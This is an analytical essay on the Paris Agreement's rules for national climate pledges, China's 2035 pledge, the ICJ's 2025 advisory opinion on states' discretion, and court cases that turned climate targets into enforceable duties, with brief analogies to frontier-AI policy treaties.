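The Paris conference let each state choose its own pledge but called for further guidance on the "features" of NDCs, the information states must give with them, and how states later account for them. In Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, the parties agreed on guidance for information and accounting in *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section*, known as Decision 4/CMA.1, and postponed the talks on features. (The CMA is the regular meeting of the parties to the Paris Agreement.) The parties also adopted the transparency rules in Decision 18/CMA.1. The two decisions limit what a state can leave unexplained, but they set no targets.

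### Seven headings and the words "as applicable"

Annex I of Decision 4/CMA.1 lists the information that a party must supply under seven headings.

| Heading | What the party must give | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | A base year or other starting point, the value of the indicator at that point, the target as a number, data sources, and when the party may revise the values | Any "other starting point" will do |
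| Time frame | Start and end dates, and whether the target covers one year or several | Little |
| Scope and coverage | The sectors, gases and carbon stores covered | The party may leave out whole sectors or gases |
| Planning process | Institutions, public participation, national circumstances, and how the global stocktake informed the pledge | Much of it only "as appropriate" |
| Assumptions and methods | Accounting methods, metrics, how the party built its baseline, and any plan to use international carbon trading | Carbon trading only "if applicable" |
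| Fairness and ambition | Why the party considers its pledge fair and ambitious, and how it has addressed progression | The party's own opinion is enough |
| Contribution to the Convention's aim | How the pledge helps to prevent dangerous climate change | No test of a good answer |

None of these headings sets a level of effort. A government could fill in all seven with a pledge to let its emissions rise, as long as it stated the size of the increase, the year it is measured from, and why it considered the pledge fair.

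Under paragraph 7, parties "shall provide" the information when they file their second and later NDCs, "as applicable to their nationally determined contributions". For first NDCs, the decision only "strongly encourages" them to do so. Article 4.8 gives that "shall" legal force, but "as applicable" means that how much a party must provide depends on the kind of pledge it makes.

States that make less definite pledges generally have to disclose less. A state that promises to cut its emissions by 40 per cent from their 1990 level must disclose the 1990 figure, its source, the gases and sectors covered, and the method of counting. A small island state may instead pledge a set of policies with no emissions target, and since it has no target to express as a percentage, it may give "other relevant information". Another state may pledge adaptation projects that also reduce emissions, such as planting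 mangroves against storms, and must then describe the projects and their side benefits.

On Rajamani's reading, each state decides what is applicable. On a stricter reading, the type of pledge determines what is applicable, so a state with a percentage target can't declare its baseline inapplicable. The stricter reading seems closer to the text, but it still lets the state choose its type of pledge. Laws that require AI developers to write safety frameworks also prescribe headings. A list of headings for national frontier-AI policies would raise the same difficulty, because a government could define "frontier system" so narrowly that most of the headings did not apply to it.

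### China's 2035 pledge against the seven headings

China, the world's largest emitter, filed its pledge for 2035 on 3 November 2025, according to the registry entry, UNFCCC's *China's 2035 National Determined Contributions* (2025). The document is 35 pages long, according to Associated Press' *China, world's top carbon polluter, is likely to overdeliver* (2025). Its main commitment is to cut economy-wide net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent "from peak levels" by 2035, "striving to do better". This is China's third pledge under the Paris Agreement, so the information in Annex I is compulsory.

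The first heading, on the reference point, causes the most trouble. China has named no base year. According to Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025), an assessment by a group of analysts who rate national pledges, China's reference point is the year in which emissions peak in its own inventories, and nobody can identify that year until it has passed. Annex I allows an "other starting point", so a peak is acceptable in form. But a party must also give the value of its indicator at that point, and the value at a peak that may lie in the future is not yet known. Even on the stricter reading of "applicable", China can say that the most important figure on the list does not apply yet and that it does not yet have to provide it.

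*China's new NDC sidesteps climate stardom*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, shows how much depends on that figure. It estimates that a 10 per cent cut would leave about 14.35 billion tonnes in 2035 if emissions peaked in 2023, and about 15.08 billion if they peak in 2028. That gap of roughly 0.7 billion tonnes is larger than the difference between a 7 and a 10 per cent cut from the 2028 peak, which is about 0.5 billion. A later and higher peak therefore makes the target easier to meet. Carbon Brief's *What does China's new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action?* (2025) quotes a warning from the think tank E3G that local authorities could treat the missing base year as a "free pass to increase emissions until 2030".

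The omission may have little practical effect. Climate Action Tracker notes that China's existing 2030 target for carbon intensity (emissions per unit of economic output) leaves limited room for emissions to grow, and the University of Maryland Center for Global Sustainability (2026) finds that emissions are already levelling off. The omission may also reflect caution more than evasion. Experts consulted by Carbon Brief took it as a sign that Chinese policymakers were not yet convinced that emissions had peaked.

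The pledge's time frame has a clear end year, 2035, which the parties had encouraged everyone to use. It has no fixed start, however, because the cut is measured from an unidentified emissions peak.

China did best on scope. The new target covers all sectors and all greenhouse gases, while the 2030 target for total emissions covered only carbon dioxide and did not specify sectors. IGSD's *A First Look at China's 2035 NDC* (2025), a note by an environmental policy institute, also lists numerical targets for forests, livestock manure and hydrofluorocarbons, the potent warming gases used in refrigerators. But the headline target is net, so it combines emissions cuts with the carbon absorbed by forests and other sinks. Annex I requires a party to state which sinks it counts but not to give a separate target for them. Readers can't tell from the headline target how much of the 7 to 10 per cent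 will come from burning less coal and how much from growing more trees.

A country can easily satisfy the fourth heading in general terms. Carbon Brief reports that China, for example, says it set its targets within the "broader context of economic and social progress" and considered domestic and geopolitical circumstances. Climate Action Tracker adds that China aligns its climate targets with its Five-Year Plans.

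On assumptions and methods, China relies on its own inventories to determine its emissions peak but does not say whether it will use international carbon credits. A party must disclose that intention only "if applicable", so a government that is undecided or would rather not say can leave it out. It is also unclear whether purchased credits could count toward the target.

China considers its pledge its "maximum possible effort". Climate Action Tracker estimates that the target would put emissions, excluding land use, 5 to 10 per cent below their 2024 level, and that existing policies would cut them by 4 to 24 per cent. Elsewhere on the same page it gives the second range as 9 to 16 per cent, so its projections are imprecise, but on either range China could meet the target without new policies. Some Chinese experts disagree. Teng Fei of Tsinghua University had called a 30 per cent cut by 2035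 "extreme", given the uncertainty about the country's development. Annex I does not settle the disagreement, because the sixth heading covers only how the party "considers" its pledge.

The seventh heading is worded as a question of fact and omits the word "considers". China answers that its target fits the scenarios for 1.5°C and 2°C of warming in the global stocktake and in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, finds that it fits a scenario closer to 3°C. The Asia Society Policy Institute calculates that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions by at least 30 per cent from their peak.

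China has given some answer under every heading, but even a careful reader can't work out how many tonnes it intends to emit in 2035.

### What expert reviewers may examine

Some of the missing figures should later appear in the reports that parties file every two years. Under Decision 18/CMA.1, a party reports the starting and latest values of its chosen indicators, and corrects the starting value when it recalculates its inventory. When the pledge period ends, it must assess whether it has met its target. Decision 4/CMA.1 also requires parties to include a structured summary of their accounting in these reports. Once China's emissions have clearly peaked, it will therefore have to state the peak level in a progress report, though not in its pledge.

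The rules are looser for poorer states. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion, and other developing countries may claim flexibility on particular items. For example, according to a training sheet from the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement, each party "shall" estimate, as far as it can, how much each of its policies reduces emissions, but developing countries that lack the capacity are only "encouraged" to do so.

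Technical experts then check whether each report follows the rules, consider how the party is carrying out its pledge and point out where it could report better. Decision 18/CMA.1 forbids them to make political judgments. They may not review whether a party's NDC, its description of the NDC, its chosen indicators or its domestic measures are adequate or appropriate. They also may not question a developing country's claim that it needs flexibility. If a Chinese report in the 2030s gave no value for the peak, the reviewers could point out the gap but could not say that 7 per cent was too little.

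Other governments may question the party in a later session, but that session is also meant to be facilitative. The compliance committee is not allowed to judge a pledge's content either. The International Court of Justice has since held that the treaty itself sets standards for that content, but the Rulebook gives the expert reviewers no role in applying them.

### The postponed talks on features

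Guidance on features could have gone further and specified what kind of pledge a state should make. C2ES's *Features and Normative Requirements for Nationally Determined Contributions* (2024), a paper by an American climate policy institute, notes that the parties have never agreed on a definition of "features", though most people take it to mean the characteristics of an NDC. After several rounds of talks failed, the parties noted in Decision 4/CMA.1 only that the treaty already outlines these features, and put the subject off until 2024.

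C2ES set out options the parties could then have considered, such as encouraging absolute targets, asking states to separate emission cuts from removals, and clarifying how to design the parts of a pledge that depend on foreign support. They could also have asked each state how it would act on the results of the stocktake. In 2024, only 66 per cent of parties' NDCs covered all sectors, and only 44 per cent covered all greenhouse gases in an economy-wide target. Guidance on separating cuts from removals would have applied directly to China's net target. But in Baku in November 2024 the parties postponed the matter again, to 2026.

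*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the conference in Antalya, Türkiye, closed on 22 November, again without consensus on the features of climate pledges. Under rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure, the unfinished item goes automatically onto the next session's agenda, but the parties have given no new guidance.

The larger failure at Antalya was over the "cover decision", the conference's overall political statement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, blame the European Union for the collapse. That dispute probably doesn't explain the outcome on features,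 since the parties adopted decisions on several other items.

The parties are also due to begin reviewing the information and accounting rules at the next session, in 2027, with a decision planned for 2028. C2ES had warned that this review might overlap with the discussion of features. Combining the two might help, since a state that opposes rules on features could accept a stricter list of information, and a decision in 2028 would come before the next round of NDCs is due in 2030.

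### Whether better description leads to better pledges

Supporters of information rules can argue that the rules lead states to make stronger pledges. An official who has to list the gases a pledge covers will notice if methane is missing, and may have to explain why. Sceptics can reply that the rules only standardise how states describe what they had already decided to do.

China's record favours the second claim. The rules dated from 2018, yet China's 2021 pledge still limited its emissions targets to carbon dioxide and specified no sectors. The rules may have been only a recommendation for that pledge, if it counted as an update of China's first. Coverage widened in 2025, but there were more direct causes than the rules. Carbon Brief describes a 2023 joint statement with the United States that promised economy-wide targets for all gases, a similar call in that year's stocktake, and a domestic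 shift from controlling emissions per unit of output to controlling total emissions. Despite the wider coverage, Climate Action Tracker judges the 2035 target no more ambitious than the one for 2030. China's 2035 goal of reusing more than 85 per cent of livestock manure repeats a figure that, IGSD notes, a domestic plan had already set for 2030.

One rule does constrain the content of pledges. Under the accounting guidance in Annex II of Decision 4/CMA.1, parties must strive to include every category of emissions in their pledges and, once they have included one, "continue to include it". They must also explain any category they leave out. China covered all greenhouse gases in 2025, so it would find it hard to drop methane in 2030. It is unclear whether "strive" also softens the requirement to keep including a category, and the rule does not affect how deep a cut must be. Still, it defines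 what progression means for coverage, which the treaty itself does not.

Information rules could also encourage imprecise pledges by making them easier to file than precise ones. There is no evidence that this was why China measured its pledge from a peak, and uncertainty about the peak is enough to explain that choice. But any state that would rather not be held to a number has this incentive.

In 2018 governments accepted a list of questions about their pledges, but they have failed in every attempt since then to agree on what the pledges should be like. This is perhaps the best evidence that they did not expect the questions to determine what they pledged. If they had, they would probably have found the list harder to accept.

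## What the International Court of Justice said in 2025 about states' discretion

In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that a state has only limited discretion over the content of its pledge under the Paris Agreement, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC). A state that files on time can therefore still breach the treaty if its pledge is too weak. Before the opinion, most specialists thought that the treaty obliged a state to file a pledge but let the state decide what was in it.

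An advisory opinion answers a UN body's legal question rather than deciding a dispute between states, and it does not bind anyone. But the treaty the Court interpreted does bind its parties, so a government that rejects the Court's interpretation needs a better one. This opinion had unusually broad backing. According to Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, the General Assembly asked for it unanimously, 98 states and 13 international organisations took part, and the judges agreed on every point. The text is in the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

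Several governments had asked the Court to leave the content of NDCs to states, arguing that each state defines its own. Rajamani quotes China's written statement, which described nationally determined action as "the principal approach" to climate change. The United States argued that the Court should regard this approach to emissions as reasonable because almost every state had chosen it.

### From the duty to file to the content of the pledge

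The Court began with the duty to file in the first sentence of Article 4.2. It classed this as a procedural obligation of result, which few lawyers would have disputed.

The Court then held that "mere formal preparation, communication and maintenance" of an NDC does not satisfy Article 4, because the content also matters. It based this on its remark that a developed state cannot satisfy the 1992 climate convention by adopting policies as a formality.

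The Court accepted that Article 4.2 does not specify what an NDC must contain, but found that it does not give states unlimited discretion either. The Court found its standards in Article 4.3, under which each new NDC "will" represent a progression and reflect the state's highest possible ambition. It read "will" as prescriptive, rejecting some governments' argument that this language encourages states without obliging them. A state's NDCs must therefore become more demanding over time, and each must be capable of making "an adequate contribution" to the treaty's temperature goal.

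Whether a contribution is adequate depends on the Agreement's temperature goal. Under Article 2, parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court took 1.5°C as the primary goal because of two later decisions by the parties. In Glasgow in 2021 they resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and in 2023, at the end of the first global stocktake, they encouraged targets aligned with that limit. The Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of the parties' later agreements about its meaning, and the Court held that these decisions were such agreements. In the 2023 decision, the parties also recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting world emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019.

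The Court added that the duties to explain an NDC and account for it would be "meaningless" if states had unfettered discretion over what to pledge. This is the least convincing part of its reasoning, because a duty to explain a freely chosen target still lets other governments see it, compare it with others and criticise it. Enabling this scrutiny is the main purpose of publicity in a hybrid design.

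Finally, the Court held that states must prepare their NDCs with due diligence, and that the standard is stringent because the threat of climate change is so serious. Each state has to "do its utmost" to ensure that its NDC shows its highest possible ambition. The standard varies with a state's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. Suppose two countries emit the same amount today and both pledge a 20 per cent cut, but one has been rich and industrial for 150 years and the other built most of its factories in the last twenty. The pledge might be enough for the newer industrial country and too little for the older one. The newer one would have to do more as it grew richer. The Court didn't say how to weigh these factors against each other, so a state's minimum pledge can't be calculated from the opinion.

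The Court agreed with most specialists that the second sentence of Article 4.2, on domestic measures, imposes only an obligation of conduct, but it held that the measures must be "reasonably capable" of achieving the NDC. The Court mentioned legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and included the activities of private companies. It rejected the argument that the plural "Parties" might place this duty on all states collectively, and read the word as "all parties", each with its own duty.

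Under the Court's reading, a state that pledges to emit more in 2035 than its last pledge allowed in 2030 is in breach as soon as it files, even if it files on time and completes every heading in the Paris Rulebook. Under the common reading before the opinion, that state would have disappointed the other parties but broken no rule on ambition. The Court did not discuss excuses for a weaker pledge, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had done so two months earlier. Shmakova (2026), in *States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement*, notes that the Inter-American Court would permit a weaker pledge in exceptional cases that the state can justify objectively.

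States still choose how to cut their emissions. Frédéric Sourgens, an energy lawyer at Tulane University, reads the opinion as an effort to make states do much more while letting them choose their own energy policies and technologies.

### What supports each conclusion

The Court drew on the treaty's words, later decisions by the parties and customary law, meaning rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding even without a treaty. The relevant custom is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It goes back to 1941, when a tribunal arbitrating between the United States and Canada held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another's. The duty now requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant environmental harm. The Court applied it to the climate, even though the harm comes from the combined emissions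 of all states.

| The Court's conclusion | Words of the treaty | Later decisions | Customary duty to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state must have an NDC on file | Sufficient: "shall" in 4.2 and 4.9 | Not used | Not used |
| Filing as a formality is not enough | Analogy with the 1992 convention | Not used | Not used |
| 1.5°C is the primary goal | Article 2 names it beside "well below 2°C" | Main support | Not used |
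| Each NDC must be more demanding than the last | "will" in 4.3 | Not used | Supports the reading |
| Each NDC must contribute adequately to the goal | "highest possible ambition" in 4.3, read with Articles 2 and 3 | Supply the 1.5°C figure and show the shortfall | Supports the reading |
| States owe stringent care in preparing an NDC | Due diligence not mentioned | Not used | Main support |
| The care owed varies between states | Different responsibilities and capabilities in 4.3 and 4.4 | The 2018 Rulebook confirms it | Care depends on a state's means |
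| States must make proper efforts to carry out their NDCs | "shall pursue" in 4.2 | Not used | Helps to set how much effort |

States would still have to file contributions even if a later court relied only on the treaty's text. Without the parties' later decisions, those contributions would still have to be adequate, but the goal might be less strict than 1.5°C. Without customary international law, the Court would have little basis for calling the standard of care stringent.

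The Court could apply customary law only because it had first rejected an argument that the climate treaties are the only law that applies to climate change. It found no sign that the parties meant to displace other rules, and observed that they could have said so. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement therefore still has the customary duty, and has the burden of showing that its policies meet it. The Court also said that a state complying with the climate treaties appears, in substance, to meet its customary duties, which accepts part of what the United States had argued. But on the Court's reading, complying with the treaties includes filing an adequate pledge.

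### The dispute over the reasoning

Rajamani thinks the analogy with the 1992 convention is "a bit more of a stretch" than the Court acknowledged. The convention obliges developed states to adopt policies, which is a substantive duty, so it makes sense to ask whether the policies could work. Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement obliges a state to file a document. A state can breach that duty by not filing, but it is harder to see how it could breach it by filing a weak document.

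The objection seems right, though it may not matter much to the result. The Court could have left out the analogy and reached the same standards through Article 4.3. Its conclusion would then depend more on its reading of "will", which is also disputed. Rajamani treats Article 4.3 as a prediction that carries a strong expectation. Shmakova, writing for a Russian legal research centre, concludes from the negotiating drafts, where "will" replaced an option with "shall", that states deliberately kept legal obligations out of the paragraph. The Court didn't discuss the drafts when it interpreted Article 4.3.

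The Court and its critics disagree less than the word "prescriptive" suggests. The Court said that "will" in Article 4.3 reflects an expectation, and Rajamani also sees a strong expectation. In Article 2, on how states will implement the treaty, the Court said only that the same verb "generates an expectation". It did not explain why the verb has a stronger effect in Article 4.3. Shmakova has a similar difficulty, because she says that Article 4.3 contains no obligations but also that the treaty generally prohibits a state from lowering its targets. She reconciles the two by treating progression and ambition as the context in which states must carry out the duties in Article 4.2.

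Rajamani nevertheless considers the content standards well defended, because she thinks they follow from reading the treaty together with current science, the duty to prevent harm and the rulings of other international courts. If so, customary law matters more than the order of the Court's argument suggests. A state can't be in breach merely for falling short of an expectation in Article 4.3, but it can breach a customary duty of care, and the expectation helps to show what that care requires. This is probably the safest way to defend the Court's conclusion, since it does not depend on the meaning of one verb.

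Rajamani's criticism of the 1.5°C finding is harder to answer. The decisions that the Court cited also "reaffirm" the full range in Article 2, and the Court did not examine whether the parties had agreed to drop the higher limit or only to take the lower one more seriously. In a separate declaration, Judge Tladi reached the same result by reasoning that the treaty is based on science and that a main target of well below 2°C would now undermine its purpose. Rajamani finds that reasoning sounder, and adds that the Court could have cited advances in the science and the work of human rights bodies. The question matters in practice because a pledge that contributes adequately to staying well below 2°C may be inadequate for 1.5°C.

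The Court required NDCs "taken together" to be capable of achieving the goal, yet it also said that each state has its own duty. The total falls short, so at least one state's pledge must be inadequate, but the opinion provides no way to tell whose, a gap that neither critic dwells on. The duty to do one's utmost is easier to apply to a single state because it depends on that state's own means.

The Court's method may also make treaties harder to negotiate. Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, for many years the US State Department's lead climate lawyer, asked in the title of a September 2025 post whether the opinion throws a "Wrench into the Negotiator's Toolbox". Negotiators often settle a dispute by choosing a verb that each side can describe in its own way. If a court later reads such a verb as legally binding, a delegation can no longer promise its legislature that the text creates no duty. The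 state may then ask for weaker wording or stay out of the treaty.

This risk is real, but the Court did not read every soft verb as binding. Under Article 4.4, developed states "should" adopt economy-wide targets, wording over which the United States had threatened to leave Paris. The Court cited that paragraph to show that more is expected of richer states, but did not turn it into a duty. Drafters therefore still seem able to use "should" without creating a duty, but not "will".

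Supporters of the opinion answer this worry by pointing to its uses. Lucas Carlos Lima, in a commentary published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, writes that delegations can use the opinion's findings as arguments in any negotiation, and that negotiators must now "work within law, not around it". *A tool for turbulent times?*, a commentary from the German development research institute IDOS, describes the opinion as an addition to diplomacy's toolbox, not a substitute for diplomacy. The opinion may be useful to a delegation that wants stronger pledges, but it does not help one that needed an ambiguous verb in order to sign.

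No one in the Paris system can apply the Court's standards, because its review bodies may not judge individual states' pledges. Rajamani concludes that the Court strengthened the content, language and precision of states' duties but did not change oversight, which widens the gap between what the law requires and what the institutions can check. Shmakova agrees that no mechanism may examine the substance of an NDC. She describes states' discretion as neither absolute nor strictly limited, because each state still decides what progression and ambition mean in its own circumstances.

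To see how states use that freedom, she read all the current and archived NDCs of sixteen parties, including the United States, India, Russia, Japan and the European Union. Most often, the parties simply asserted that their pledge was ambitious. Some gave reasons, such as a higher target than before or a comparison with similar countries. The United Kingdom, which was not among the sixteen, assessed its pledge against the temperature goal, the latest science, the results of the stocktake and independent advice. A state can misapply a standard that binds it, so these practices don't refute the Court, but they show how little the standard had restricted states before anyone outside could enforce it.

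### How governments responded

The first annual climate conference after the opinion, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, did not mention the opinion in its decisions. Its main decision repeated the full temperature range from Article 2 and only encouraged parties to align their pledges with global net zero by about mid-century, "with a view to keeping 1.5°C within reach". Rajamani says one could read the restated range as a rejection of the Court's view or, at best, as "studied indifference". Shmakova reports that the Arab Group blocked references to the opinion in decisions on the fund for loss and damage.

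Few NDCs cite the opinion either. According to Rajamani, only recent pledges from small island states, including the Bahamas, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, had done so by March 2026. Most targets for 2035 were not compatible with 1.5°C. This is weak evidence about the opinion's effect, because the pledges were due in February 2025, five months before the Court gave its opinion, and many governments that filed late had probably settled their targets by then. The pledges due in 2030 will be the first that governments can prepare with knowledge of the opinion from the start. Some national courts already cite it in their rulings.

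The General Assembly was more welcoming, and on 20 May 2026 it endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (IISD, *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). Vanuatu had introduced the resolution with a group of states including the Netherlands, Kenya, Colombia and Singapore. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it. The United States had also lobbied against the text, according to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026). The resolution called on states to comply with their duties as the Court had set them out, under both the climate treaties and customary international law (Rive, *UN General Assembly endorses ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026).

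The resolution does not bind states either. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) considers it important because states affirmed what they believe the law requires. Customary law depends partly on such beliefs, so the vote may strengthen the part of the Court's reasoning that rests on customary law. But governments gave up little by supporting the resolution. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026), a statement from a campaign group that welcomed the resolution, criticizes the follow-up mechanism for excluding any assessment of compliance or finding of responsibility.

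Voting rules probably explain part of the difference between Belém and New York. The Assembly decides by majority, while the climate conferences work by consensus, which lets a few determined states keep a reference out. The parties also have not agreed on their own standards for the content of pledges. In 2026, Rajamani saw "no resolution in sight" in their talks on the features of pledges.

### What drafters of other pledge treaties can learn

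A court may read content standards into a pledge clause when the treaty also states a common goal. Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement required only a filing and some effort, but the Court could go further because Article 2 named a goal and Article 4.3 tied each pledge to the state's best effort. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI treaty that obliged states to file a national frontier-AI policy and declared a shared aim of preventing catastrophic harm from AI. A government that filed a policy with no bearing on that aim could not safely assume that it had complied.

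A court would find AI policies much harder to judge in detail than climate policies, because AI risk has no numerical goal like 1.5°C. It could probably tell an empty policy from a serious one, but not whether one serious policy was more adequate than another. The International Court of Justice also based its strict standard of care on the customary duty to prevent environmental harm, and whether any similar duty exists for harm from AI systems is an open question.

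Governments that want full freedom over the content of their pledges can write it into the treaty. They could state that the common goal sets no standard for individual pledges, or that later conference decisions don't affect the treaty's meaning. Such clauses would be embarrassing to defend in public, but leaving them out might later count against those governments. Omitting any role for a court would not be enough, because the General Assembly can vote to request an advisory opinion from the International Court, and no state can veto the request.

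## Courts that turned self-set climate targets into enforceable duties

No body in the Paris system may judge whether a state's pledge is adequate, but national courts sometimes can. Since 2015, claimants have won climate cases against governments in the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and against Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights. Hardly any asked a court to enforce a Paris pledge itself. They relied on a right or statute that the court already had to apply, and used climate targets to show that the government had breached it.

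### Human rights

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands because the government was on course to cut emissions by at most 17 per cent between 1990 and 2020. In 2015 the District Court of The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in December 2019. According to *The ‘Highest Possible Ambition’ on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard* (Mayer 2024), the Supreme Court interpreted the European Convention on Human Rights as requiring the State to act consistently with the 2°C goal, and took this to mean a 25 per cent cut. The rights at issue were those to life (Article 2) and to respect for private and family life (Article 8).

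The 25 per cent figure was the bottom of a range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had given for developed states in 2007, not a current Dutch target. But the Supreme Court did hold the State to its own earlier view to some extent. The Netherlands had aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, and the Court faulted it for not explaining why a lower figure had become acceptable.

In *The Bonaire Climate Case* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholars Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt write that the State made little effort to carry out the 2015 order, although it applied immediately. Emissions did fall by about the required amount in 2020, but the pandemic and low gas prices contributed substantially to the drop.

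The European Court of Human Rights ruled in April 2024 that Switzerland had breached Article 8, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, the KlimaSeniorinnen. Switzerland had missed its own target for 2020, its legislation had a gap after 2024, and it had not quantified how much it could still emit.

The District Court of The Hague (2026) later summarised the test from this case. States have little discretion over whether to cut emissions and which goals to pursue, but a wide choice of measures. They should set a timetable for carbon neutrality and intermediate targets, show that they are meeting those targets, keep them up to date and act in good time. One failure doesn't necessarily breach Article 8, because a court must assess the policy as a whole. These duties resemble the Paris cycle of pledging, reporting and updating, except that a court can enforce them.

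The European Court left the choice of measures to the Swiss government, under the supervision of the other member states. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough, but the supervising governments kept the case open in March 2025.

The Bonaire case applied the same test to a government's defence of its own targets. Bonaire is a Caribbean island that has been part of the Netherlands since 2010. According to the entry *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v the Netherlands* in the litigation database Climate Case Chart, the District Court allowed Greenpeace to represent the residents in September 2024 but rejected the separate claims of eight individuals. Greenpeace wanted the court to order net-zero emissions within Dutch territory by 2040, net zero by an earlier date when cuts financed abroad were included, and a national carbon budget.

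The State relied on the common reading of the Paris Agreement before 2025, under which countries set their own targets. It added that the Netherlands no longer needed its own NDC because the European Union files one for all its members. The Dutch Climate Act already aimed for a 55 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, and for net zero by 2050.

The court criticised the 2030 figure in the Act as only an aspiration, which both sides agreed the State had less than a 5 per cent chance of achieving. It also criticised the lack of concrete instruments for 2030 to 2050 and the State's failure to quantify its remaining emissions clearly, even though the finance ministry had warned in September 2023 that the country would use up its carbon budget within two years. The court found discrimination against Bonaire, because the European part of the Netherlands had had an adaptation strategy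 since 2016 and the more exposed island still had none. It remarked in passing that if the EU's pledge falls short of UN standards, the Netherlands must file its own.

Some of this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the treaty. The court treated Article 4.4 as obliging developed states to adopt absolute, economy-wide targets, although the article uses "should", a word the United States had insisted on in Paris. It also took the 43 per cent cut by 2030 that the parties had recognised as necessary for 1.5°C and made it the minimum for each developed state, though the conference decision gives only a global figure. De Jong and van Asselt, who are sympathetic to the outcome, object that the court seems to treat such decisions as equal to treaty provisions. The court cited the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion for the 1.5°C goal, but they say it ignored the opinion's reasoning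 about when conference decisions bind.

On 28 January 2026 the court ordered the State to put absolute, economy-wide targets into national legislation within eighteen months, with intermediate targets up to 2050, and to disclose its remaining emission allowance. The State must also have an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire in place by 2030. The court refused to impose Greenpeace's net-zero dates or a carbon budget. In its reasoning, it called six months a reasonable deadline for disclosing the allowance, but its order mentioned only eighteen months. By September an MP was asking about a report that the government had moved the date. The climate minister agreed in her reply, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Teunissen over het niet voldoen aan* (Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, 2026), that the State has to obey court orders like everyone else.

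The government had appealed in April and asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order on targets. It argued, among other things, that international aviation and shipping fall under the rules of UN organisations, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Staat gaat in hoger beroep tegen uitspraak klimaatzaak Bonaire* reports. On 24 November 2026 the Court of Appeal exempted those two sectors and otherwise refused the request. Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports that Greenpeace had never asked for an order on aviation and shipping, so the lower court should not have given one. The exemption therefore did not depend on the government's argument about UN rules. Gore-Langton's *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling* (2026) reports that the deadline for the rest of the order is still 28 July 2027. The Court of Appeal has yet to rule on the main questions and may still reverse the judgment.

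### Constitutions

In Germany, a group of claimants, many of them young, challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The Act required a 55 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set annual limits up to that year, but left the later limits for the government to decide. In March 2021, in *Neubauer*, the Federal Constitutional Court held the Act partly unconstitutional. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and parliament had itself tied that duty to the Paris temperature goal in the Act. The Court reasoned that if the country used up most of its remaining emissions before 2030, the cuts needed afterwards would be so steep that they would restrict almost every freedom the constitution protects.

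The Court ordered parliament to specify by the end of 2022 how emissions would fall after 2030, but it did not find the 55 per cent target too low. Parliament went further within months, raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent and bringing the deadline for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the Act, replacing strict yearly limits for each sector with a test of total emissions over several years. A court can probably prompt a better target more easily than it can stop a later parliament from relaxing the rules for meeting it.

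The South Korean Constitutional Court reached a similar result in August 2024, in cases brought by children and young people. Korean law set a target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030, but set nothing measurable for 2031 to 2049. The Court let the 2030 target stand but held that the lack of measurable targets for the later years violated the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and gave the legislature until 28 February 2026 to amend the law. In November 2025 the government announced a cut of 53 to 61 per cent by 2035. This range for a single year does not supply the path to 2049 that the Court asked for.

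### Planning statutes

The Irish and British cases did not depend on a constitutional right, because each country's parliament had ordered ministers to write a plan and described what the plan had to do.

Ireland's climate act of 2015 required the government to specify how it would achieve a low-carbon economy by 2050. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, argued that the government's 2017 plan did not do this. The Supreme Court agreed in July 2020 and quashed the plan. It held that a plan must be specific enough for a reasonable and interested member of the public to judge whether it is realistic, and that parts of this one were too vague or aspirational. The group also argued that the plan violated rights to life and bodily integrity, but this failed because the group is a company and has neither right. The following year parliament passed a stronger act, with carbon budgets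 and a 51 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 from 2018 levels.

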